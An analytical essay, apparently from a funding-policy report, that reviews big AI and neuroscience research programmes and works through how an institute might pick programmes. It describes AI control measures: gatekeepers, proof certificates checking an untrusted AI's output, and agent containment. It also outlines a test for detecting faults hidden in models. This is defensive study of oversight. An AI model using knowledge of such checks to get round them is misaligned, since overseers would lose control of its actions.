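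Some of the research did need longer to produce results. The Army never received its driverless vehicle, but the work on it, together with a related project at Carnegie Mellon University, laid much of the groundwork for self-driving cars. Supporters also claim that DART, a program the US used from 1991 to plan military transport, saved as much within a few years as DARPA had spent on AI in three decades. That figure is hard to check because it depends on what the same planning would have cost without DART.

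Industry also overtook parts of this programme. DARPA supported Thinking Machines, a company whose largest early computers had 65,536 simple processors. It went out of business in 1994, as cheaper machines built from standard processors took over much of the market.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of its first two "flagships", ten-year research programmes meant to cost about €1 billion each. The neuroscientist Henry Markram proposed to simulate the human brain on a computer, down to individual cells, by combining data about its parts. He and his colleagues hoped the simulation would help doctors treat brain diseases and engineers design better computers.

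The EU eventually paid €607 million towards the Human Brain Project, according to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), which the Commission ordered. National governments and other funders were supposed to provide much of the rest of the budget. But by 2015, according to Research Professional News, the project faced lower EU funding, wider scientific goals and national agencies that were reluctant to join.

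Six proposals competed for the flagship money. In *Flagship Afterthoughts*, Frégnac (2023) writes that most participants in the winning brain project were convinced from the start that nobody would achieve the promised simulation of a whole human brain within ten years. Frégnac took part in the project's first phase and later became one of its critics. He also reports that the Commission's final contract differed considerably from the proposal the judges had chosen, with more emphasis on databases and computing and less on basic brain science.

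A contest can favour overestimates even when every applicant is honest. Suppose six teams each have a 10% chance of success, and each team's own estimate is equally likely to be 5%, 10% or 15%. There is a 91% chance that at least one team estimates 15%, so a funder that picks the most confident team will almost always pick one that overestimates its chances by half. Deliberate exaggeration makes the error larger.

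In spring 2014, less than a year after the Human Brain Project began, it emerged that its leaders planned to drop research on cognition, which covers abilities such as memory and perception. An open letter that July attacked both the science and the management, and more than 800 scientists signed it, according to *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (Theil, 2015). The project agreed to mediation, and a committee of 27 scientists examined the dispute. The committee, with two members dissenting, agreed with the critics on almost every point.

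The committee's March 2015 report criticised the concentration of power in a few leading scientists. It also asked the project to break its simulation into smaller, better-defined goals (Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project*, 2015). The project replaced its three-member executive committee with a 22-member board. It restored research on cognition, opened part of its budget to outside teams and began to combine its detailed simulations with models that start from behaviour. Pipa and colleagues say it followed the recommendations in full. But at the time Zachary Mainen, who co-wrote the letter, doubted that the new board would make a practical difference (Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*).

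By 2023, the project had not simulated a whole human brain, but it had produced a detailed three-dimensional brain atlas, more than 3,000 publications, 12 start-ups and EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers share data, models and computing power. The Commission granted another €38 million to develop EBRAINS until 2026.

The Human Brain Project's most promising medical result is a method for building a computer model of an individual epilepsy patient's brain, which may help surgeons find where seizures begin. Thirteen French hospitals were testing it in a trial planned for 356 patients, but the results were not available when Pipa and colleagues finished their report in July 2024. Viktor Jirsa said in Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* that the method would not have reached clinical trials without the project, but he led the work and so has the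 most reason to claim this.

The project made less difference to its "neuromorphic" computers, which imitate networks of nerve cells. Both main systems, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, came from earlier research programmes. The project paid for software that gave outside users access to them, and it helped develop second versions. Companies, meanwhile, built most of modern AI on graphics processors. Pipa and colleagues note that the original proposal did not mention artificial intelligence.

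Pipa and colleagues conclude that the project transformed several areas of brain research and that a set of small grants could not have done the same. They also record failures, including early cognition research that produced no major breakthroughs and a clinical data platform that few people use. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* presents their assessment as an independent endorsement, but all five evaluators had taken part in the Commission's earlier reviews of the project, so they were partly judging the results of their own advice.

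Frégnac finds the results disappointing for the money and sees no new theory of how the brain works. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he told a journalist, whose article was reposted by Redian News. But he thinks the project was "probably worth a try".

Frégnac contrasts the Human Brain Project with the other flagship chosen in 2013, which studied graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. By its final report, the graphene project had delivered 60–70% of the specific applications it had promised, and its 17 spin-off companies had raised over €130 million. Both projects had the same funder, the same term and similar planned budgets, so those factors alone cannot explain the brain project's troubles. Frégnac attributes graphene's success mainly to its industrial organisation and technical goals. But a project with such clear applications may also have needed public money less,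 and we cannot tell from the figures he cites what companies would have done without it.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The fourth case, DARPA's Explainable AI programme, deals directly with trust in AI. DARPA planned it in 2015 because the most successful models were also the hardest to understand. The programme's manager, David Gunning, listed questions that users should be able to answer, such as why a system made a decision, when it fails and when they can trust it (Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*).

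The programme funded about a dozen research teams from 2017 to 2021. Some modified neural networks to learn features people could recognise. Others used models with a simpler structure, or built a second model to explain the first. The teams also had to design ways to present explanations to users. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes how a separate team studied the psychology of explanation and helped work out how to test the results. DARPA backed several methods and planned their evaluation from the start, whereas Markram's project had a central method and a goal that few participants expected to reach.

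Gunning and Aha aimed for users who trust a system "appropriately", which is different from trusting it more. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Users who accept every answer make 80 correct decisions. If explanations help them reject 12 of the 20 wrong answers but also lead them to reject four right ones, they make 88 correct decisions. Explanations that merely sound convincing make users more confident but leave them with 80 correct decisions. A programme that measured only whether users trusted the system more would count both outcomes as progress.

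According to *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, DARPA's call for proposals promised a library of software that others could use to build explainable systems. The programme produced an open-source toolkit, a much more modest goal than a digital brain and an easier one to achieve. Its larger aim remains unmet. The experts surveyed in 2025 ranked whether interpretability methods can be trusted among the more promising areas for new funding, which suggests that four years of work had not settled the question.

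The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation added to an opaque model can misrepresent what the model does, and that people should instead make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to understand. DARPA had partly guarded against this problem by also funding simpler models. Rudin's advice is harder to follow with general-purpose language models, because nobody has built a simple model with comparable abilities.

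The field also moved quickly while the programme ran. DARPA asked its teams to work on classifying events in collections of images, text and other data, and on controlling autonomous systems in simulated missions. Both were sensible choices in 2016. By the time the programme ended, OpenAI had released GPT-3, and companies were turning to models that could do many different tasks. The research on how people respond to explanations probably kept its value better than methods built for one type of model. An institute could make its programmes more durable by spending part of its budget on tests and measurements that do not depend on how today's models work.

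*DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, is a public account of what succeeded and failed in the programme, but its authors come from DARPA, a naval laboratory and a private company. A new institute should pay outsiders to write such an account and give them access to the original proposals.

### Failed bets and badly chosen ones

A bet is badly chosen if the funder could have seen at the time that it was not worth its cost. By that standard, the Fifth Generation project was a reasonable bet that failed. Logic programming was a leading approach in 1982, and no one could have known how fast ordinary processors would improve. MITI's mistakes were building special hardware for a single approach and keeping most outsiders from using the software for a decade. It could have tested the idea on ordinary computers first and spent part of the money on another approach,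 such as neural networks, which it did not fund on a similar scale until the 1990s.

Strategic Computing is harder to classify because it combined many bets. Its research on driverless vehicles was a good long-term choice, even though the Army got no vehicle from it. Its timetable was a mistake because it required several unproven technologies to be ready at the same time.

The Human Brain Project has the weakest case as originally proposed. A small chance of success would have been acceptable, but if most participants thought the main goal was unreachable in the time available, the expected benefit came from the project's other work, and the Commission should have compared that with other uses of the money. The same €607 million would have paid for about 300 grants of €2 million, a typical size for the European Research Council. Those grants would also have produced publications, software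 and some start-ups, so producing these does not by itself justify the project.

The project also had an unresolved scientific problem. *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders*, a critical essay, argues that Markram's method averaged away biological detail that may determine how a brain behaves, but concedes that nobody had a simple solution at the time. The Commission could have tested the method on a smaller brain. Scientists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 nerve cells, since 1986, but in 2013 they still could not simulate its full behaviour. The project did plan to work on the mouse brain before the human brain, and a firm review between the two stages would have limited the money lost if the method failed.

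DARPA's Explainable AI programme was a well-chosen bet that partly succeeded. It addressed an important problem, tried several methods and tested them on users. How much difference it made is less certain, because other researchers were already working on the problem. For example, LIME, a widely used method for explaining individual predictions, appeared in 2016, before DARPA's teams began.

### What four cases can establish

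An institute cannot estimate from these cases how often big bets succeed. They are well known partly because they were large and controversial, and a different selection would look better. For example, TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) credits DARPA's CALO project, which began in 2003, with opening the way to Siri and other voice assistants. Even a random sample of four would be too small, because if the true success rate were 30%, all four would fail 24% of the time.

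A single case can still show that a danger is real. ICOT's machines show that several designs can all depend on one doubtful assumption, and the flagship contest shows that a funder can select a project whose own scientists do not believe in its main goal. The cases are weaker evidence about causes. The brain project had an unrealistic goal, a powerful leader and a heavy administration all at once, so its history cannot show how much each contributed to its problems.

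Hindsight also makes these choices hard to judge, because logic programming looks worse now that neural networks have succeeded. The scientists who signed the 2014 open letter objected to the Human Brain Project before knowing how it would end, so their objections are better evidence of a bad choice than its final results. Frégnac's account of participants' private beliefs was published in 2023, and memory may have exaggerated their early doubts. An institute could settle such questions by asking a programme's researchers anonymously, before it signs the contract, how likely they think the programme is to reach its goal.

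## A case followed closely: the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million attempt by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. It began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. ARIA has already cancelled an award worth almost a third of the budget, moved the programme into a different field and appointed a new director. It published its reasons at each step, so we can compare them with the selection rules now, without the hindsight that makes finished programmes hard to judge.

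### ARIA's three tests

The UK government set up ARIA in 2022 as a British version of DARPA. According to ARIA's *Funding*, each programme costs £10–100 million and consists of a portfolio of projects. The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, lists ARIA's three tests. A programme should aim for a capability that:

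- changes people's view of what is possible or valuable;
- could bring "massive social and economic returns";
- is unlikely to come about without ARIA.

The first two tests together resemble the blueprint's rule on big bets, and the last is its rule of additional impact. None of the tests measures how likely the programme is to succeed.

Critics have questioned whether ARIA's grants benefit the UK. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA gave nearly £9 million to an American company backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI to develop energy-efficient AI. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams. The grant is unrelated to Safeguarded AI, but it shows how hard the last test is to apply. ARIA's reply covers where the money goes, but not whether a company with wealthy investors would have done the work anyway.

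In making the case for Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple argued that very little research went into quantitative safety guarantees because most people thought them impossible or impractical. He planned a demonstration to answer each objection.

### The 2024 plan

Dalrymple began with the limits of testing. Suppose a company asks a model 3,000 randomly chosen questions and finds no unsafe answer. It can be 95% confident that the model gives unsafe answers less than about 0.1% of the time, but only to questions of the same kind. Users will ask other kinds of questions and build the model into larger systems that the company never tested. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every plausible starting condition, even if there are infinitely many. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a 2025 web page about the programme, compares this to the guarantees people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

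The plan had four main components:

1. A *world model* describes mathematically the surroundings in which the AI will act. For a power grid, it would cover the generators, the lines and the demand for electricity. Human experts check it.
2. A *specification* states what must not happen in that model. For example, it might limit the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
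3. A *proof certificate* is evidence that the AI system meets the specification, in a form that a small, simple program can check.
4. A *gatekeeper* lets the AI act only within the limits that the certificate establishes. If the check fails, a backup controller takes over, which performs less well but has stronger guarantees.

The plan relies on certificates being much easier to check than to find. Suppose a controller halves any deviation x in a grid's frequency every second. Nobody can simulate every starting value, but someone can propose the quantity V(x) = x² and check that it falls each second, from x² to (x/2)² = x²/4. This algebra covers every starting value and proves that a deviation never grows. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. For a complex system, researchers could leave the search for such a function to a powerful AI they don't trust, because a wrong answer would fail the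 check.

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each of which was meant to disprove one common objection.

| Technical area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling (then called "scaffolding") | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Software that experts without mathematical training can use to write models and specifications |
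| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification would not be economically competitive | A simulated controller with proven safety limits that also performs better than uncertified ones |
| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | An organisation that uses one in its regular operations |

ARIA funded 22 theory projects under tooling, all named in its list of funded teams, *Safeguarded AI*. Nine of the titles refer to category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, or to one of its tools. In the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann calls this approach the programme's bet. If the approach proves too unwieldy for practical software, many of the projects could fail together. The list also includes work on learning theory and on particular kinds of certificate, which should depend less on category theory.

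In April 2025 nine teams started work on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one team that wanted to use AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the British grid. The team's leader, Thomas Morstyn, said the lack of rigorous safety methods was the main obstacle to adoption by industry. ARIA had brought this stage forward after outsiders advised it to learn early what users need.

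Dalrymple's larger aim was an international agreement to use very powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He modelled the choice as a game between competing developers. In his estimate, people in 2024 thought the approach would take 30 years and deliver 3% of the economic value of unrestricted AI, so nobody would agree to wait for it. A successful programme would change those beliefs to 13 years and 6%, and each developer would then do best to cooperate as long as the others did too. The numbers are assumptions in a simplified model, but they show that the plan required the technology to work, the world to believe in it, and governments then to act.

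### Technical objections and replies

The most basic objection is that a proof applies only to a model of the world. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong that proofs about physical systems can at best cover rough approximations of those systems, and that the AI threats people fear most are too complex to model.

Suppose a certificate proves that a controller has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, provided the world model is right. If the model has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, and the controller would cause harm 10% of the time in that case, the actual risk is about one in a thousand. Almost all of that risk comes from errors in the model, so a stronger proof would hardly reduce it.

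Dalrymple planned for some of this. A world model can leave a quantity unknown within a range, and the proof then has to hold for the worst case in that range. While the system runs, software checks incoming data against the model for anomalies. These measures would reduce the 1% in the example but could not eliminate it, because experts can set a range only for the unknowns they have thought of. Dalrymple also wanted the first applications to come from fields that scientists understand well and can predict. That makes success more likely, but it is a partial concession to Dickson, because the threats Dickson had in mind lie outside such fields.

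Specifications raise a similar difficulty, because a system can meet its specification and still do something its users hate if nobody thought to forbid it. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. The programme therefore funds tools that show users edge cases and hidden assumptions, as well as research on how the people affected can agree on acceptable risks. It is too early to say how well either will work.

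The objection about cost has the best reply so far. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals on cybersecurity, says that it took about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, a small operating-system core. That is roughly 340 lines per person per year. But AI is good at searching for proofs. In a test the call cites, which used 12,504 specifications, ordinary language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The specifications were already written, so the results do not address the objections about models and specifications.

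### The award that ARIA cancelled

In June 2025 ARIA's call for machine learning proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation in the UK. The winner would train AI systems to help experts write world models, reason consistently about those models, verify that a plan is safe, and produce controllers that pass verification. Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, because ARIA doubted that they would meet its standards of governance and security. Applicants also needed at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders.

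ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI abilities, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce would "come online soon by default".

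Dalrymple says he told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that he could stop so late, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling.

Suppose the new organisation had a 30% chance of producing the abilities, and the chance that others would produce them in time rose from 20% to 80%. The formula for additional impact would then give 0.06 times the value of the result, down from 0.24, even though the applicants were as good as before. The area was neglected when ARIA planned the programme but had stopped being neglected before the money was spent.

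The same news made tooling more attractive. A better general model competes with a specialised one, but it also produces more proofs to check, which makes a proof checker more useful.

Cancelling did some harm, mostly to the applicants. ARIA had funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals of 30–50 pages, according to the 2025 call and ARIA's archive of funding calls, *Safeguarded AI*. Other applicants had prepared at their own expense, and all of them had to find outside backers. A funder that often cancels this late may receive fewer good applications. Still, cancelling was probably much less harmful than spending £18 million on work that others were about to do.

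### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA then reconsidered the applications. It had planned to choose two to four of them in July 2026 and develop them into working products. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's page as of November 2026, explains why it dropped this second phase. The agency had wanted to show that developers could release powerful AI in a much safer form than a general-purpose chatbot. One hypothesis was that dangerous dual-use AI (AI with both beneficial and harmful uses) might not become openly available, but ARIA now considered this "falsified". Existing projects could finish, and a few might receive extensions, but the programme's new focus would be cybersecurity.

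Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. She had helped run the programme since before its launch, so ARIA kept her knowledge of it. Unlike the newcomer who cut DARPA's AI spending in 1987, she had a stake in the original plan, though she had already helped decide to cancel the programme's machine learning award.

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 has two technical areas, tooling and applications. Tooling covers theory, infrastructure, ways for people to work with AI on proofs, and the social question of who sets the specifications. She says that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to attacks and failures. She also lists open questions, including who will maintain the free software after 2027 and whether advanced models will stay steerable until 2030.

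The case for cybersecurity rests partly on an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, which used formally verified software in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. ARIA argues that attackers currently have the advantage because defenders must secure every entry point. If a program is proven to behave only as intended, attackers have no unintended behaviour to exploit.

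The call of May 2026 offered £20 million. ARIA wanted three to six "blue" teams, with £2.5–3.5 million each, to build and verify important software, and an independent "red" team to attack it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building, one of attacks and one of review, after which each team chooses a new target. A project running from September 2026 to the end of November 2027 has time for about eight cycles. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing power, so computing could take £1.6 million, around half of a typical grant.

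By late November 2026 ARIA had committed £22 million, slightly more than it had planned, to eight cybersecurity projects. According to ARIA, they range from software for containing AI agents to protection for the code on millions of Android devices. The call remained open, and ARIA reviews new proposals every quarter.

The new focus suits the technology because engineers can describe what a program may do far more completely than they can describe a city or a human body. The objection about world models is therefore weaker here. Even so, ARIA excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems or arrive through a supplier. It estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from the kind that proofs could prevent.

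The programme has also become less relevant to a trustworthiness institute. Proving that AI-written code is correct does not help a hospital predict which medical questions a model will get wrong. Under the 2024 plan, the programme would have tested whether people can rely on an AI system that acts in the physical world, though it did not promise to solve the hospital's problem for general-purpose models. Some of the current tools may still help with that testing later.

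### Whether the new focus passes the tests

ARIA estimates that a robust solution to cyber defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year to the world. If so, £22 million would be well spent even if the chance of finding that solution were one in 45,000 and the benefit lasted only a year. With an estimate this large, almost any proposal would look worthwhile, so a funder cannot use it to choose between them. A more useful figure would be the cost of the attacks that each team's software could prevent.

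The programme's additional impact is also less certain than it was in 2024. Far more people work on cybersecurity than on safety guarantees for AI, and the British government is spending heavily on cybersecurity. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that new projects to improve cyber defences will receive £130 million, almost six times as much as ARIA's eight projects. That money does not appear to be for mathematical proofs, so the programme may still fill a gap in a crowded field, as a test of other people's interpretability methods would.

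AI companies could close that gap soon. They already use their models to find security flaws. In one example from the 2026 call, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox in two weeks. Finding flaws does not prove that none remain, but ARIA reports growing investment in models that can write proofs. Dalrymple hopes that companies will train their models on ARIA's free tools, because a proof checker gives feedback that a model cannot easily cheat. But if the tools are that useful for training, companies have a good reason to build their own. Their progress could then overtake part of ARIA's tooling, as it did the machine learning award.

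### The assumptions that failed

ARIA's original plan assumed that somebody had to pay for specialised AI systems to write models and proofs. Dalrymple had always intended to build on the leading companies' models, so he expected them to improve, but not so fast. The evidence that public money is no longer necessary is incomplete. Ordinary models can now write many verified programs, but the £18 million was also meant for other work. Nobody has yet shown that these models can help experts model a power grid accurately or train a controller with proven safety limits. ARIA cancelled the award based on a forecast, which was reasonable because waiting for proof would have meant spending the money first.

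The plan also assumed that dangerous AI might remain available to only a few groups. Under the 2025 call, advanced AI would have stayed inside a secure facility, and only narrow applications with guarantees would have left it. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems whose owners choose to use one, so it helps much less once anyone can obtain a dangerous model without it. ARIA has not said which model or release proved this assumption wrong, so its claim is hard for outsiders to check.

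Hopes for an international agreement weakened at the same time. In Dalrymple's model, players will wait for guaranteed-safe AI if it arrives soon and earns a large enough share of what unrestricted AI would. Faster progress makes both conditions harder to meet, because players lose more with each year of waiting and unrestricted AI would earn more.

The machine learning award, the physical applications and the hope of an agreement all depended on assumptions about the pace of progress at the leading AI companies, so faster progress undermined all three. Listing each part's assumptions could have revealed this shared dependence. Tooling survived because faster progress made it more useful. An institute could protect its portfolio in the same way, by including some programmes that gain from events that would ruin the others.

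### A sound review or a moved goal

ARIA's supporters can cite this as a good example of stopping early. The agency cancelled the award before spending the £18 million, gave a reason that outsiders can partly check, and acted within weeks. ARPA-E rarely cancelled even much smaller projects. Dalrymple had also allowed for partial success from the start, writing in his 2024 thesis that the programme would be valuable if any of its three demonstrations succeeded. If only the tooling is completed, calling that a partial success would therefore not be a new excuse.

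A sceptic would answer that nobody had planned this review. It arose from a conversation, and ARIA had published no conditions for cancelling the award. The programme's own staff and their managers made the decision, and the only detailed account of it comes from ARIA. In the interview, Dalrymple explains why tooling was a better use of the £18 million than machine learning, but he does not compare tooling with ARIA's other programmes, where the money might have done more good.

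The goal has also become easier to reach. In 2024 Dalrymple promised a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds, and hoped for a scientific consensus that would change how the world deploys AI. Ammann defines success within the programme's lifetime as "credible proof points" and a toolkit that makes them possible. She expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends, and she may well be right, but nobody can hold ARIA to that in 2027.

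The cybersecurity projects face a stricter test than most research, because an independent team attacks their work every eight weeks. But the builders choose a new target after each cycle, with ARIA's approval. This lets them set harder targets as AI improves, but also avoid a target that proves too hard. The attackers' reports will be most useful if ARIA publishes them along with the targets that teams gave up.

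Both readings are partly right, because ARIA made two different decisions. Cancelling the machine learning award was a sound use of new evidence, even without a formal review point. Replacing the programme's goal may also have been wise, but the original goal should still count as missed. An evaluator in 2027 should therefore judge the programme against both its 2024 and 2026 theses. It has fallen short of the 2024 thesis, because it gave up its plan to use a gatekeeper in a physical system and has so far failed to build international consensus. It is too early to judge it against the 2026 thesis.

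ARIA could also make the first decision easier to judge. Its 2025 call asked applicants to measure what ordinary AI tools could already do on each of the award's four tasks, and to predict how far general progress would improve the results. ARIA could publish these answers with the applicants' permission. Dalrymple's forecast will have been right if general models can do all four tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, ARIA may have left a gap that nobody else has filled.

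## Applying the rules: a worked selection and its trade-offs

ARIA could reconsider Safeguarded AI on its own merits, but an institute with a fixed budget also has to compare programmes. Petropoulos and colleagues describe how a single programme would win approval. To choose between several good ones, the institute can use the formula for additional impact.

### How a programme would win approval

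The blueprint's procedure has six steps:

1. The institute issues an open call for ideas or defines a problem area.
2. It appoints a programme director on probation. The director of research then picks a panel of independent experts from several fields.
3. The director and the panel refine the plan for three months. As at ARIA, the director has to present a strategy, a budget, measures of success and review points.
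4. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute's leadership decides.
5. The leadership puts the programme in a lower or an upper security tier. It then runs either as a distributed programme, with outside teams across Europe, or with an in-house team.
6. After five to seven years, the institute publishes the results, licenses them to companies or, in rare cases, turns them into a product of its own.

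Five directors would lead the institute, and one of them, the executive director, could overrule the others. They would answer to a board of political representatives, one from each member country, which would appoint the executive director but stay out of daily decisions. Two boards of independent experts would advise the institute. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the institute and comment on the first choice of programmes, and the Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on enlarging programmes and releasing models.

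This procedure puts most of the scrutiny before approval, which suits programmes that need freedom afterwards. But the same panel would help improve the plan, recommend whether to approve it and then evaluate the programme for years. After three months of joint work, its members may be reluctant to reject a plan they partly wrote. The institute could keep them as advisers and get the recommendation from experts who had no part in the plan. The Mission Alignment Board has a similar weakness, because its members would propose their own successors and could all end up thinking alike.

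The procedure also assesses programmes one at a time, so the leadership could approve three good plans without noticing that they rest on the same assumption. Deciding on plans in batches, perhaps twice a year, would be better.

### Four candidates with invented numbers

Suppose the institute has €3 billion and four candidates, three from the blueprint's foundational and hardware programmes and one from its scaling programmes. All the numbers here are invented, and only the method is meant for real use.

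| Candidate | Payoff | Chance of success | Chance that others deliver | Cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | €40bn | 30% | 45% | €1bn | Today's type of model stays in use |
| Verifiable architectures | €70bn | 10% | 10% | €1bn | Someone can specify what a general-purpose model must never do |
| Hardware-based oversight | €40bn | 10% | 5% | €1bn | Governments require the chips |
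| Trustworthy foundation model | €80bn | 30% | 60% | €2bn | Today's type of model stays in use |

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build applications. The foundation-model and interpretability programmes share an assumption, which the companies working on both problems also rely on. Suppose this assumption has a 75% chance of being true, and everyone fails if it is false. If it is true, the institute has a 40% chance of success with either programme, while others have a 60% chance in interpretability and an 80% chance with the foundation model.

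The next table shows how each candidate's expected benefit shrinks as the calculation takes more into account.

| Candidate | Payoff × chance of success | Minus what others would deliver | Allowing for the shared assumption | Per €1bn of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable architectures | €7.0bn | €6.3bn | €6.3bn | €6.3bn |
| Interpretability | €12.0bn | €6.6bn | €4.8bn | €4.8bn |
| Hardware-based oversight | €4.0bn | €3.8bn | €3.8bn | €3.8bn |
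| Trustworthy foundation model | €24.0bn | €9.6bn | €4.8bn | €2.4bn |

The foundation model has by far the largest expected benefit in the first column but the smallest benefit per euro in the last. Leaders who applied only the rule on big bets would fund it first. It loses most of its lead because companies will probably build something similar, and half of the rest because the institute would tend to succeed when the companies do.

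### The best set for €3 billion

The institute can afford either the three cheaper programmes, or the foundation model and one other. If the programmes solve different problems, their benefits add up.

| Set | Expected additional impact | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least one success that others would not have delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, architectures, hardware | €14.9bn | 43% | 28% |
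| Foundation model, architectures | €11.1bn | 37% | 14% |
| Foundation model, interpretability | €9.6bn | 48% | 17% |
| Foundation model, hardware | €8.6bn | 37% | 15% |

The three cheaper programmes are the best choice for additional impact. An institute that mainly wanted a success to show would instead choose the foundation model and interpretability programmes, which have a 48% chance of producing at least one. But in most of those cases, somebody else would have produced the same result, so a success rate can be a misleading measure of whether public money made a difference.

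### Which guesses change the choice

| Changed guess | Best use of €3 billion |
|---|---|
| Others have less than a 48% chance of delivering the foundation model, instead of 60% | Foundation model and architectures |
| The foundation model costs €1bn instead of €2bn | Interpretability, architectures and the foundation model |
| No government will require oversight chips | Interpretability and architectures, with €1bn held back |
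| Verifiable architectures have a 5% chance of success instead of 10% | No change |

The choice depends most on the guess about what others will do. If the leadership had ignored the shared assumption, the foundation model would have entered the best set as soon as the others' chance fell below 58%, which is too close to 60% for anyone to tell the two apart. Allowing for the assumption lowers that threshold to 48%, so the choice is safer than it first looked.

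The cost could also change quickly. Juijn and colleagues point out that if companies publish models as good as the best private ones, the institute would gain little from building its own from scratch and should start from the published ones. That might halve the cost and put the foundation model in the selection instead of hardware. But other teams could start from the same models, and if this raised their chance from 60% to more than 63%, hardware would be the better choice again.

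Verifiable architectures, by contrast, stay in the best set until their chance of success falls below about 1.6%. That reflects their assumed payoff of €70 billion, which the leadership should question first. The leadership could ask the panel for the lowest payoff its members would defend in public and repeat the calculation with that figure.

### A sample review point

Suppose the institute approves the three cheaper programmes, and the interpretability programme aims to let outsiders tell when a model has a hidden fault. That programme's first review could look like this.

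| | |
|---|---|
| Date | Two years after the start |
| Spent by then | €200 million of €1 billion |
| Test | An outside team makes 100 versions of a large model and hides a fault in 50 of them. The programme's researchers examine the workings of all 100 and say which are faulty. |
| Comparison | A second team tries to do the same just by asking the models questions. |
| The programme ends if | its researchers classify fewer than 65 versions correctly, or fewer than the second team |
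| It also ends if | someone else has published a method that passes the same test |
| Who decides | The leadership, on the outside team's figures |
| If it ends | The researchers publish the method and the test results, and €800 million returns to the common budget |

Researchers who were guessing would reach 65 about 0.2% of the time. If the method is right 75% of the time and questioning is right 65% of the time, bad luck would end the programme in about 6% of cases, which is an acceptable error rate when €800 million is at stake.

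The test compares the method with simply questioning the model, because a method that explains a model's workings is of little use if an ordinary conversation reveals as much. It uses a large model because success on a small one may not carry over. New papers or striking examples would not count.

### Neglect and available talent

Neglected areas have few specialists, and public bodies struggle to hire even in established fields. An audit cited by Petropoulos and colleagues found that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, had only 36 staff after a recruitment drive. EuroHPC blamed the scarcity of specialists and its small administrative team. In the US, the Government Accountability Office, which audits public spending for Congress, found in *Biomedical Research* (2024) that the health agency ARPA-H had hired 66 scientific staff without a process for planning its workforce.

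A programme can also depend too heavily on one person. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records that work on a programme about tools for collective decisions stopped while its director was on extended leave. This risk is greater in a neglected field, where few people could step in.

In the worked example, the architectures programme would keep its place even if a weaker team halved its chance of success, so a shortage of specialists need not rule out a neglected area. But by the end of the three months, the director should be able to name a deputy and the first ten or so researchers who have agreed to join. If the director can't find them, the institute could spend a small sum on training and reconsider the programme two years later.

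### Ambition and measurable milestones

A director who must pass reviews has a reason to set easy milestones. Suppose a programme needs two results, each costing €100 million to attempt. One is hard, with a 20% chance of success, and the other is routine, with a 90% chance. The programme has an 18% chance of success in either order. If the team attempts the hard result first, the expected cost is €120 million, because the first attempt usually fails and the institute stops there. If it attempts the routine result first, the expected cost is €190 million, but the programme passes its first review 90% of the time rather than 20%.

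The panel should therefore ask which part of a programme is most likely to fail and insist that the first milestone test it. This will make the institute's early record look bad, so its leadership has to warn the member countries.

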